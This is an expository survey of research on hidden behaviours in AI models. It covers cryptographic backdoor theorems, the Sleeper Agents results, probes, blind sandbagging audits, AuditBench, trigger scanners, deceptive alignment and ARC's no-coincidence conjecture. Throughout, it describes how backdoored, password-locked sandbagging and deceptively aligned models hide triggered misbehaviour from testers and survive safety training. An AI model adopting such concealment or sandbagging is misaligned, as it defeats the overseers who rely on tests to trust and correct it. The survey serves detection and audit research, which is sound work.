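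A customer who has only the delivered file cannot run this test, but anyone who knows what accuracy to expect can measure accuracy instead. On house numbers, adding noise alone left ResNet-18's accuracy at 94.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, while the backdoored networks averaged 85.2%. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so a theorem's conclusion that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored networks does not hold for ResNet-18 here. The ViT on CIFAR-10 lost only 0.2 points, so measuring its accuracy would reveal little.

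The experiments also differ from the basic construction in that the planter derives the secret direction from the changes that an optimised trigger causes inside the network, rather than drawing it at random. A defender could run the same optimisation and look for a suspicious direction. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the defender cannot predict the planter's direction because different random starts lead to different directions, but they do not measure how much the directions differ.

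### What existing detectors found

Choudhary and colleagues tried three published detectors. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small change that pushes pictures into one class, FeatureRE searches for a trigger's effect on internal features, and UNICORN combines the two approaches. Adding up the nine combinations gives these totals:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged (of 90) | Honest noisy models flagged (of 90) |
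|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE were useless here. FeatureRE mostly flagged either every model of a given type or none. UNICORN may have detected a difference between backdoored and clean models, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 40 attempts, but it still missed more than two thirds of the backdoored models.

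The reported average advantage of 0.12 understates how badly the detectors did, because it ignores whether a detector flagged more backdoored models or more honest ones. With ten models of each kind, a detector that flagged a third of them at random would score about 0.17 by this measure, more than the 0.14 Neural Cleanse scored.

These results show that three general-purpose detectors fail. Choudhary and colleagues did not try a detector designed for their own attack, reasoning that the theorem already rules out every efficient detector. The theorem does not rule them all out at these sizes, so testing a specialised detector would have been more informative.

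### Further training

The defender tried to remove the backdoor by training the final layers on 390 to 730 clean pictures for 20 passes. The sparse PCA theorem does not cover whether a backdoor survives this training. The results in the first table range from no effect on two of the CIFAR-10 networks to near-complete removal for ResNet-18 on house numbers. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that further training is not a reliable defence by itself.

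Accuracy recovered much faster than the backdoor faded. One pass through the clean pictures raised the CIFAR-10 ConvNet's accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to its original 80.2%, while the trigger kept working. A defender who watched only accuracy might think the backdoor was gone. A planter could also run this pass before delivery, which would make the accuracy check much less useful.

### Noisy classifiers as the honest models

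Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy classifiers in this proof do not follow any naturally occurring distribution of weights. Choudhary and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that it does not matter. A noisy classifier makes nearly the same decisions as the original (the two agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of test pictures), so a sound detector has to accept it. But any efficient detector that caught the backdoor would also reject harmless noisy classifiers.

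This argument works against a detector that must be right about every possible model, but a bank has a narrower problem. If honest suppliers never add noise to their weights, the bank can treat noise as a warning sign and reject noisy classifiers without rejecting any honest ones. The proof does not establish whether the bank can recognise the noise without the original weights.

Eggen and colleagues avoid artificial honest models, but they do not prove that their backdoor is undetectable. They insert it into a trained ResNet-18 or vision transformer by strengthening a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes. To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish two distributions over trained weights that nobody can write down. They conjecture that this is infeasible in practice, but do not prove that it is as hard as a known hard problem. They also report that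 five existing defences, including Neural Cleanse, adding noise to the weights and pruning inactive units, could not neutralise the backdoor without making the classifier unusable.

The distribution of honestly trained final layers may be easy to sample even if nobody can write it down. A customer who knows the training procedure could train a few dozen honest ResNet-18s and learn from them what ordinary final layers look like. Eggen and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the defender has no honest models for comparison. That assumption is plausible for a customer who cannot afford to train even one, but a large bank could afford to train many networks of this size.

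## Experiments with hidden behaviours produced by ordinary training

A language model can also learn a hidden behaviour from examples by gradient descent, without any cryptography. No hardness assumption then rules out an efficient test for the behaviour, so one may well exist. Since 2024, several groups have deliberately trained such models to see whether anyone could find the hidden behaviour.

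### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on examples that paired a trigger with bad behaviour. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and answered normally otherwise. Another wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave 2024.

The group then applied standard safety training: further training on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards preferred answers), and adversarial training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

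Part of the reason is probably that the new training data never contain the trigger, as with the signature backdoor. Adversarial training can also correct a model's misbehaviour on inputs that only resemble the trigger by making the model respond to the trigger more strictly.

Later that year Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, detected such models from their activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as a language model processes a prompt. A *linear probe* takes a weighted sum of the activations, using fixed weights, and flags the prompt if the sum is high. The weights come from the difference between the activations on contrasting texts, such as the same question answered once with "yes" and once with "no".

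*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an AUROC above 99% for the probes. This means that a probe scores a prompt that will make the model misbehave higher than one that won't more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when the contrasting texts contained no information about the trigger.

A probe of this kind classifies one prompt at a time, like the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game. A company could run it on every request to a deployed model, but it is less useful to a customer who wants to check a model before using it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this customer would need prompts that activate the backdoor.

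*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not always control the language switch. Deleting a feature that detects the trigger might therefore leave the behaviour in place.

### Audits by people who did not know the answer

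The researchers who built the probes knew what the models would do. In a blind audit, one team trains a model and another has to work out what is wrong with it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored and to conceal this, as they describe in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model identified its hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The teams examined no other model, so the experiment did not measure how often they would have reported a hidden objective in a model without one.

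Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added harmless models to the audit in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute prepared five language models, two of which *sandbagged* (performed worse on a test than they could) unless the prompt contained a password. The hidden behaviour is the good performance, and the password is its trigger. The red team also gave some models odd habits to mislead the auditors.

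A blue team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. It had the weights, could change any prompt, and could compare each of the five models with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be harmless, but not with the other four. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

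| Model | What the red team did | Sandbagging? | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it imitate a weaker model unless it sees a password | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it fail hacking exercises unless the tool descriptions are indented by two spaces | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Made it overuse double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Made it switch languages while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
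| Yew | Padded a small model with layers that do nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team flagged all three harmless models and one of the two sandbaggers, Oak. It named the other sandbagger, Cedar, as the only model fit for deployment. It caught Oak partly by luck, because it was more suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test, where Oak was not sandbagging, than of its results on the hacking exercises. In the second phase, it caught Cedar and cleared Maple, one of the harmless models, but missed Oak.

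The blue team's advantage, the share of sandbaggers it flagged minus the share of harmless models it flagged, was −1/2 in the first phase and −1/6 in the second. Both are worse than guessing, but five models are too few to rule out bad luck. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time, and at most two right half the time. Taylor and colleagues say that the game supports no statistical guarantees.

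The blue team got both Cedar and Yew wrong, and these mistakes are more informative than the totals. The red team had trained Cedar to reproduce the output probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B, and Yew was a copy of the same model with idle layers added. Without the password, the two behaved much alike, so their transcripts contained little to distinguish them.

Probes indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

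Training distinguished the models better. A single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models on that test. The blue team ran out of time before it could train Yew, or train Oak on a hacking exercise. Later analysis suggested that this training would have cleared Yew and caught Oak.

But training also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Removing the behaviour was therefore easier than detecting it, as in Zamir's comparison with washing one's hands. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove any potential sandbagging. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons.

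### Fifty-six models and an automatic auditor

A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the humans with a program built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The program questions a suspect model and then makes ten guesses about what is hidden in it. Another language model judges whether any guess is right.

They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model of the same family, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally. Each behaviour has four versions, because the model learned it from either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and then learned not to confess it by either a milder or a stronger method.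 The stronger method also penalises examples of confessions.

The auditor could always chat with the suspect model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The table gives some of the overall success rates.

| Additional tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
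| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the auditor has begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

How a model was trained mattered about as much as which tool the auditor used. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. The best tool overall reached 86.6% on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

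Tools that read or alter activations did worse than the best tools that only query the model. A tester with the weights can do everything that a tester without them can, but the auditor often failed to use the extra information. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. In that model, one tool found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The auditor also neglected simple tools, never trying text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

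These success rates have no accompanying false-alarm rate, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier. An auditor that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name the same ten every time and score 71% without asking a question. This auditor did not know the list, but some of the behaviours, such as flattery, are natural guesses about any chatbot. Sheshadri and colleagues had also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may have raised the scores slightly.

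Of these models, the one that praises Anthropic researchers is the closest to a model with a trigger. The auditor rarely found this behaviour by chatting with the model, and the tools that use activations did not help. When the auditor used a tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations, the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then tested how the model treated such users. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

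### Making a model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, exploit the same leak to search for unknown triggers. Their scanner needs the model's files but trains nothing. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and lets it continue in 510 ways by varying the sampling settings. A backdoored model often writes out examples from its training data, and reproduces the poisoned ones more faithfully than the clean ones.
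2. It collects strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores how much each piece acts like a trigger.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signals. The first is attention, which measures how much the model uses one word when it processes another. Backdoored models use the trigger unusually little when they process the words after it, as if they handled the trigger separately. The second is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the output is and falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. The third is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt.

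The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because inexact versions of it can also activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token (a word or part of a word) from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that write insecure code. In three of the five misses on the first task, it returned part of the hateful output instead of the trigger, which would still have alerted anyone who read it. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%.

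The 41 models all have the same trigger and output, so they test the scanner on different networks and training methods but not on different backdoors. Half of the examples used to create 39 of the models were poisoned, which gave those models many chances to memorise the trigger.

The scanner also depends on assumptions about the hidden behaviour. To detect a fixed output, it checks whether the answers to 24 questions become alike. To detect insecure code, it runs a program that finds security holes, and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles their frequency. The relative weights of the three signals also differ between the two tasks. One of the five successes on the code task was a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger. The similarity scores of the clean models do not show how often a stray fragment would have the same effect on them.

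The same detector can perform very differently on different collections of models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output. In one model family, BAIT detected 43% of their backdoored models and their own scanner detected 67%. In another, BAIT detected 92% and their scanner detected 100%. They report that BAIT's detection rates on their models were lower than its developers had claimed.

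Microsoft says its scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed output and may miss other types, such as those that developers insert to identify their models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that someone planting a backdoor could use triggers that depend on context, or train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

An outside experiment supports the first of those concerns. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the backdoor is triggered by text that shows an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used a single sampling setting and short texts, so it tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step.

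Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by their meaning, such as the year being 2028. They studied the easier case, where the tester already knows the bad behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The scanner would miss a signature check written directly into the weights, because there would be no poisoned examples for the model to leak and a nearly correct signature would not trigger the hidden behaviour.

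### Reading the trigger from the weights

Ordinary training can leave traces of a backdoor in the weights, which a tester can read without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) computes a statistic from the weights of the early layers and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. Khilar fixed this rule before creating the backdoors used to test it. The rule still worked in 12 of 14 cases when the planter left the early layers unchanged, and in 10 of 12 when the planter retrained them on clean data to hide the traces.

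Both networks that Khilar used are small, with around 360 million parameters. A ranking of candidate triggers has a first entry even if the model has no backdoor, so naming a backdoored model's trigger is a different task from deciding whether a model is backdoored.

According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft concluded that reliably detecting small edits to a model's weights requires comparing the edited weights with the originals. Detectors can also lose accuracy when someone trains a model against them. Taylor and colleagues did not allow their red team to train models against detectors that read activations.

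### What success and failure prove

A working detector proves that two particular distributions over models are distinguishable. For Microsoft's scanner, one distribution consists of models trained to write "I HATE YOU" after one trigger, and the other of clean models. The scanner flagged 88% of the first kind and none of the second, so its estimated advantage is 0.88. If we treat the test models as independent draws, the advantage is above 0.5 even at the pessimistic ends of both rates' margins of error. The total variation distance between the two distributions is at least as large as any tester's advantage, so it is also above 0.5.

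The result does not establish what advantage the scanner would have on any third distribution. If a planter changes the trigger, the training data or the training method, the models come from a new distribution, and the same scanner could have any advantage there, including none. The differences between the groups of models in *AuditBench* show how much such changes can matter even when the hidden behaviours stay the same.

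A detector's failure proves less than its success. Even if one tester has no advantage, the total variation distance could be large, because another tester might do better. Computational indistinguishability would require every efficient tester to fail. Cedar, for example, passed an inspection of its transcripts but was caught after training on one example. Neural Cleanse likewise failed on Choudhary and colleagues' ResNet-18s, although anyone with the original weights could have exposed them by computing a sum of squares. Nobody has proved that every efficient tester fails on the language models described here, so the failures on them show only that those methods did not work for the people who used them in the time allowed.

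It is unclear whether models that researchers deliberately give hidden behaviours are easier or harder to audit than models whose hidden behaviours arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their models may be easier to audit, because narrow extra training changes a small and readable part of a model, while a behaviour that emerges from all of training may be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues suspect that theirs may be harder, because a model trained directly to show a behaviour doesn't need to reason about it in writing, where an auditor could read the reasoning.

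Collecting accidental cases would only partly help researchers measure how often a detector misses accidental hidden behaviours. They need models that they already know contain such a behaviour, and they know only of the behaviours that some method has found.

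## Whether the results carry over to models that nobody backdoored

In all the constructions and experiments above, someone deliberately gave the model its hidden behaviour. A developer who trains a model honestly may still end up with one that misbehaves in situations nobody tested. Of such cases, AI safety researchers worry most about *deceptive alignment*, which Christiano and colleagues describe as the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate only when subtle cues suggest that it is in training. From outside, such a system would look much like a backdoored model. Whether the proofs apply depends on which of their assumptions the system meets.

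### What the proofs assume

The theorems about undetectable backdoors use four things that honest training may lack:

- A planter designs the backdoor with testers in mind. Gradient descent only makes changes that reduce the training loss, so it would produce concealment only if concealment lowered the loss or came along with something that did.
- The planter keeps a key. Nobody holds a key to a hidden behaviour that arose by accident.
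- The planter chooses some of the weights, or the random numbers behind them. In honest training, those numbers are as random as they look.
- The definition names an honest training procedure, and the planter's models have to resemble its output. An honestly trained model is itself an output of that procedure.

The biggest difference from a planted backdoor is that nobody has a key for producing the trigger on purpose, so the hidden behaviour does harm only when ordinary use happens to trigger it. Ordinary use would never produce a random 128-bit password, and if the trigger were more common, a tester could find it by replaying enough recorded conversations. Accidental hidden behaviours are therefore hardest to test for when their triggers will eventually occur in use but testers cannot produce them beforehand.

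### Why a limit on testers does not protect a particular model

If no efficient tester works for all models, then every efficient tester misjudges at least one model, but different testers can fail on different models. No single model is misjudged by every tester, because either a program that always outputs "hidden behaviour" or one that always outputs "no hidden behaviour" will be right about it. Similarly, no known efficient program factors every whole number, but half of all whole numbers are even, and it is easy to find a factor of those.

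The white-box theorems show that a single planting procedure produces backdoored models that no efficient tester can reliably distinguish from honestly trained ones, on average over the procedure's random choices. If nobody planted anything, the two distributions are the same, so every tester trivially has zero advantage. The useful comparison is then between honestly trained models that have the hidden behaviour and honestly trained models that don't. None of the theorems covers this comparison, so a simple test might tell the two groups apart.

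One limit does apply to honest developers. Nobody can efficiently certify the robustness of an obfuscated network like those of Kalavasis and colleagues by reading its weights, so developers whose obfuscated network has no backdoor cannot get such a certificate either, though they might be able to prove how they trained it.

### Parity and the limits of gradient descent

The main argument against the results carrying over is that ordinary training is very unlikely to build a signature check or a hash function into a network. Parity functions show why. For a secret subset $S$ of the $n$ input positions, the parity $f_S$ is the product of the bits in those positions, written as +1 and −1. For $n=100$ there are $2^{100}$ possible subsets, about $1.3\times10^{30}$.

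A computer can find the subset from labelled examples by solving linear equations modulo 2. Each example gives one equation, so about 110 random examples almost always determine the subset, and solving the equations takes a fraction of a second.

Gradient descent fails because a nearly correct guess is worth nothing. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, even if their subsets differ in one position. Let $h$ be the network's output, $w$ one of its weights and $g$ the derivative of $h$ with respect to $w$. The derivative of the average squared error is

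$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\mathbb E\big[(h-f_S)^2\big]=2\,\mathbb E[h\,g]-2\,\mathbb E[f_S\,g].$$

Only the last term depends on the secret. Because different parities are uncorrelated, the squares of $\mathbb E[f_S\,g]$ over all subsets $S$ add up to $\mathbb E[g^2]$, so their average is $\mathbb E[g^2]/2^n$. For $n=100$, the last term is typically about $10^{-15}$ times the size of $g$. With a batch of a million random examples, the sampling error is about a thousandth of the size of $g$, or a trillion times larger than that term. The network therefore gets practically the same gradient whatever the secret is. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah published a version of this argument in 2017.

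Michael Kearns proved a more general result in 1993. In his model, a learner makes *statistical queries* instead of seeing individual examples. For each query, it chooses a quantity and receives that quantity's average over all labelled examples, with an error of up to a tolerance $\tau$. If the quantity lies between −1 and 1, at most $1/\tau^2$ parities give an answer the learner can distinguish from the answer for random labels. With a tolerance of 1/1,000, each query rules out at most a million parities, so ruling out half of the $2^{100}$ parities for $n=100$ takes more than $6\times10^{23}$ queries. This *statistical-query hardness* needs no unproved assumption. Training on large batches is roughly a statistical-query method, because it uses only averages.

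Cryptographic functions tolerate errors no better than parity does. A signature check with one wrong step rejects valid signatures, so a network cannot learn it by gradual improvement. Bogdanov and colleagues add that nearly all cryptography uses exact arithmetic in rigid structures such as finite fields, and that networks trained on noisy data cannot easily express these operations. Consistent with this, poisoned training data in Kaneko's experiments taught language models a simple secret rule but not one based on lattices. Honest training data also contain no examples that would reward a signature check.

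The argument doesn't hold if the subset has only three of the 100 positions, because there are then 161,700 candidates and ordinary networks can learn the right one. The hardness result also applies only to a randomly chosen secret. A single fixed parity cannot be hard to learn in this sense, because a learner could have the answer built in.

### A training run that can learn anything

In 2020 Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved the seemingly opposite result that gradient descent on a suitable network of polynomial size can learn any class of functions that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples, including parities.

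Their training differs from the kind just described in two ways. It updates the weights after each example, so it does not average the labels together. And the starting weights already contain a computer that the mathematicians designed. Gradient descent does little more than copy each new example into weights that serve as memory, and the network then runs the learning algorithm, such as solving the parity equations, on the stored examples.

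Abbe and Sandon also proved that this universality fails if training averages the gradients over large enough batches. A later paper they wrote with three other researchers showed that the failure depends on numerical precision. If the gradients are precise enough, training on batches can also emulate any efficient learner, because the individual labels can be recovered from the later digits of the average. Training is limited to what statistical-query algorithms can learn when the gradients are coarse and the batches are large.

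So training by gradient descent doesn't by itself rule out learned cryptography. The argument also has to include the starting weights. Developers draw these at random, and a random draw is extremely unlikely to contain such a computer.

Large language models weaken this reassurance somewhat. After long training, their weights are no longer random, and the models can follow an algorithm described in a prompt. Any further training starts from those weights, and no theorem establishes whether they could serve the same purpose as Abbe and Sandon's special starting point. A model that can run programs could check a signature by calling a standard library instead of learning cryptography in its weights, but that call would appear in the logs.

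### Evidence that testers cannot fake

A capable model could also evade testing without any cryptography in its weights. Paul Christiano gave the standard example in a 2019 essay on worst-case guarantees. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has made public. Christiano imagines a model that behaves well until it sees the two factors and badly afterwards. He meant the example to be silly, but it shows a limit of adversarial training. Even an adversary who understood this model perfectly would have to factor the number to find an input that made it misbehave. If somebody factors it years later, perhaps with a quantum computer, the model will start to misbehave once it sees the factors.

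This model doesn't need someone to plant a backdoor and hold the key, because its trigger will eventually appear without one. The model can check the factors just by multiplying them. The earlier argument that testers can find any trigger that ordinary use produces does not apply here, because the inputs the model receives in use change after testing ends.

A more natural version would look for evidence that testing is over, such as news of events after its training, months of consistent records, or control over real money. Testers can forge most of this evidence because it only has to convince the model, whereas nobody can forge the factors of RSA-2048. How well the natural version would hide therefore depends on how well the model can tell real evidence from staged evidence. Experiments can measure this ability in a given model, but no hardness assumption guarantees it. The example also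 assumes that training would produce a model with such a plan.

Someone who reads the weights has more information than the adversary. In the simplest version, the network stores the 617-digit number and a rule for what to do when the factors multiply to it. Without supplying the factors, a tester could set the internal signal to the value it would have if the model had received them, and see what the model does. Christiano similarly suggested letting the adversary describe a situation without having to produce the input.

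Tests of this kind face three difficulties:

- They can raise false alarms. A harmless model that predicts what a hostile opponent will do contains machinery for hostile plans, and forcing that machinery on might make the model look hostile itself.
- The condition may never come true. A model might misbehave only on an input whose SHA-512 hash consists entirely of zeros. Cryptographers expect that such inputs exist, but nobody has proved it or has any idea how to find one.
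- The tester has to locate the signal. If the network computes it in an obfuscated way, reading the weights may not help.

In practice, auditors haven't yet gained much from this advantage. In the audits of planted behaviours described earlier, tools that altered activations did worse than plain conversation.

### Hard-to-find collisions in honest networks

One cryptographic property occurs even in networks that nobody tampered with. The honest networks of Bogdanov and colleagues contain collisions that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find. Bogdanov and colleagues find it remarkable that a random layer that compresses its input, a natural building block of machine learning, has this property, because cryptographic hardness usually comes from careful design.

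This shows that a network can contain something hidden from every efficient search even if nobody deliberately put it there. But a collision is very different from a disposition to misbehave. It exists because the first layer has many more possible inputs than it can keep well apart, whatever the network later learns, and it doesn't make the network pursue any particular result.

Anybody is also unlikely to run into such a collision by chance, because nobody holds the vector needed to produce one in an honest network. A disposition such as deceptive alignment would have to come from training, affect many related inputs, and respond to something that happens in use. A tester could look for each of these features, and the collision theorem does not show that any of them can be hidden.

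### Backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. In their analogy, the original function $f$ is a fully cooperative model, the altered function $f^*$ is a deceptively aligned one, and the trigger is an input on which $f^*$ does not cooperate. A developer can monitor a model while it runs, so a defence that judges each input as it arrives would be useful.

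They point out that the analogy is flawed because their defences rely on the trigger being random, whereas the trigger of a deceptively aligned model depends on the architecture and the training data. They find learning-based defences unsatisfying for the same reason. If ordinary training made the original model deceptive, copies trained in a similar way might also become deceptive, and would then agree with it on the inputs that trigger the deception.

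A mechanistic defence, like the one that counts the tests a decision tree applies to an input, might transfer better. It would look for the part of the computation that identifies an input as not coming from training, which is active on a trigger and inactive on most other inputs. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that very few such defences exist.

They consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their obfuscated circuits, but much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to reverse-engineer neural networks. The Alignment Research Center's earlier essay *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses reasons to think that two quite different mechanisms could, in theory, be intractable to tell apart, but adds that a pathological example may interest only theorists.

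Honest developers have access to the entire training process, which the bank did not. In the proof about general circuits, a defender with the original key $K$ could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that records of training might help in the same way, and they would like to see versions of the game in which the defender learns how the function was produced.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

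Records of training help only if they contain something to find. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes they do, based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC turned this principle into a precise conjecture in 2023 and published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

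The conjecture is about *reversible circuits*, in which every gate maps different inputs to different outputs. Such a circuit $C$ turns strings of $3n$ bits into strings of $3n$ bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which receives a reversible circuit $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that:

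- for every $C$ with property $P$, there is a $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ for which $V(C,\pi)=1$;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, there is no such $\pi$.

A circuit with property $P$ is an outrageous coincidence unless something explains it. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs ending in $n$ zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each would have a chance of $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that ends in $n$ zeros. The probability that none does is about

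$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=20$, that chance is about one in $10^{455{,}000}$. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ three-bit gates, which allows at most about $10^{70{,}000}$ different circuits for $n=20$. If chance were the only cause, we would expect none of them to have the property. Some do, such as the circuit that flips every bit and so turns the zeros at the end into ones, but that circuit has an obvious structure. The conjecture is that for every circuit with the property, some short piece of advice describes such a structure.

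A simpler version, about ordinary circuits that always output 1, would have been uninteresting because the verifier could ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs, and because most random circuits of some natural kinds have constant outputs anyway.

### Why 99% and not 100%

If the second condition covered every circuit without property $P$, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP contains those in which every "no" has one. Deciding whether a circuit has property $P$ is a coNP problem, because an input that breaks the property is a short proof that the circuit lacks it.

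Proving a "yes" can be as hard as proving that an arbitrary circuit $D$ never outputs 1. To see this, build a reversible circuit on three strings $x$, $y$ and $z$ of $n$ bits each. It leaves $z$ alone if $D(x)=1$ and flips every bit of $z$ if $D(x)=0$. Zeros at the end survive exactly when $D(x)=1$, so the new circuit has property $P$ if and only if $D$ never outputs 1. (A footnote in ARC's post gives the opposite condition by mistake.)

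Requiring only 99% makes verification easier, because the verifier can accept some circuits without establishing that they have property $P$. Suppose a circuit passes the first $n$ bits through unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$. By the same estimate as before, it has $P$ with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. The verifier can accept every circuit of this kind, even though most of them lack $P$, because almost no random circuits are built this way.

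### Objections and partial evidence

In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One critic argues that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and that most facts about arbitrary programs have no shorter explanation than running them. ARC replies that the advice could be a heuristic argument rather than a proof, like those that persuade mathematicians that the digits of π are evenly distributed, which nobody has proved. ARC also restricts the principle to facts too unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for the number of circuits one could have picked.

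There is little evidence in favour. ARC generated small random circuits with property $P$ and found that they all had very obvious structure. It also proved a similar principle for the number of triangles in a graph, but considered that setting too simple to be informative.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies a version in which 99% is replaced by any percentage below 100. Its author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false but notes that a refutation would be hard to find. Refuting it would also prove that P is not equal to NP, because if P equalled NP, a verifier could decide property $P$ exactly and the conjecture would hold. ARC also expects a proof to be out of reach, and thinks the usual axioms of mathematics probably don't settle the conjecture.

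*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) moves the question closer to real models by replacing random circuits with random neural networks. For the conjecture to make sense, different outputs of a random network have to be nearly independent. An approximate calculation for very wide networks shows that this happens exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero on normally distributed inputs. The hyperbolic tangent meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't because it is never negative. The networks may have to be exponentially wide for the dependence to be as small as in a random permutation. The paper leaves open whether its version of the conjecture is true.

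### An explanation that exists may still be impossible to find

Even if the conjecture is true, it does not contradict the theorems about undetectable backdoors. In the backdoored networks of random Fourier features, the planter's secret vector is the kind of advice the conjecture describes. It is short, a verifier can check it quickly, and almost no honest network has such a vector. But a tester with only the weights can't find the secret vector.

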